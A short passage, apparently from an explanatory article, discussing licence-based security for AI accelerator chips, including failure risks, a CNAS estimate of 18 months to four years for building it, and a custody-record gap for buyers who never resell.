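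An honest buyer's accelerator would also stop working if an earlier seller had failed to sign or if the licence service went offline. The government that controlled the licences could also shut down computing in allied countries. CNAS estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security into new chips. Until such licences exist, a foreign buyer can ignore the custody record if they never plan to resell to anyone who checks it.
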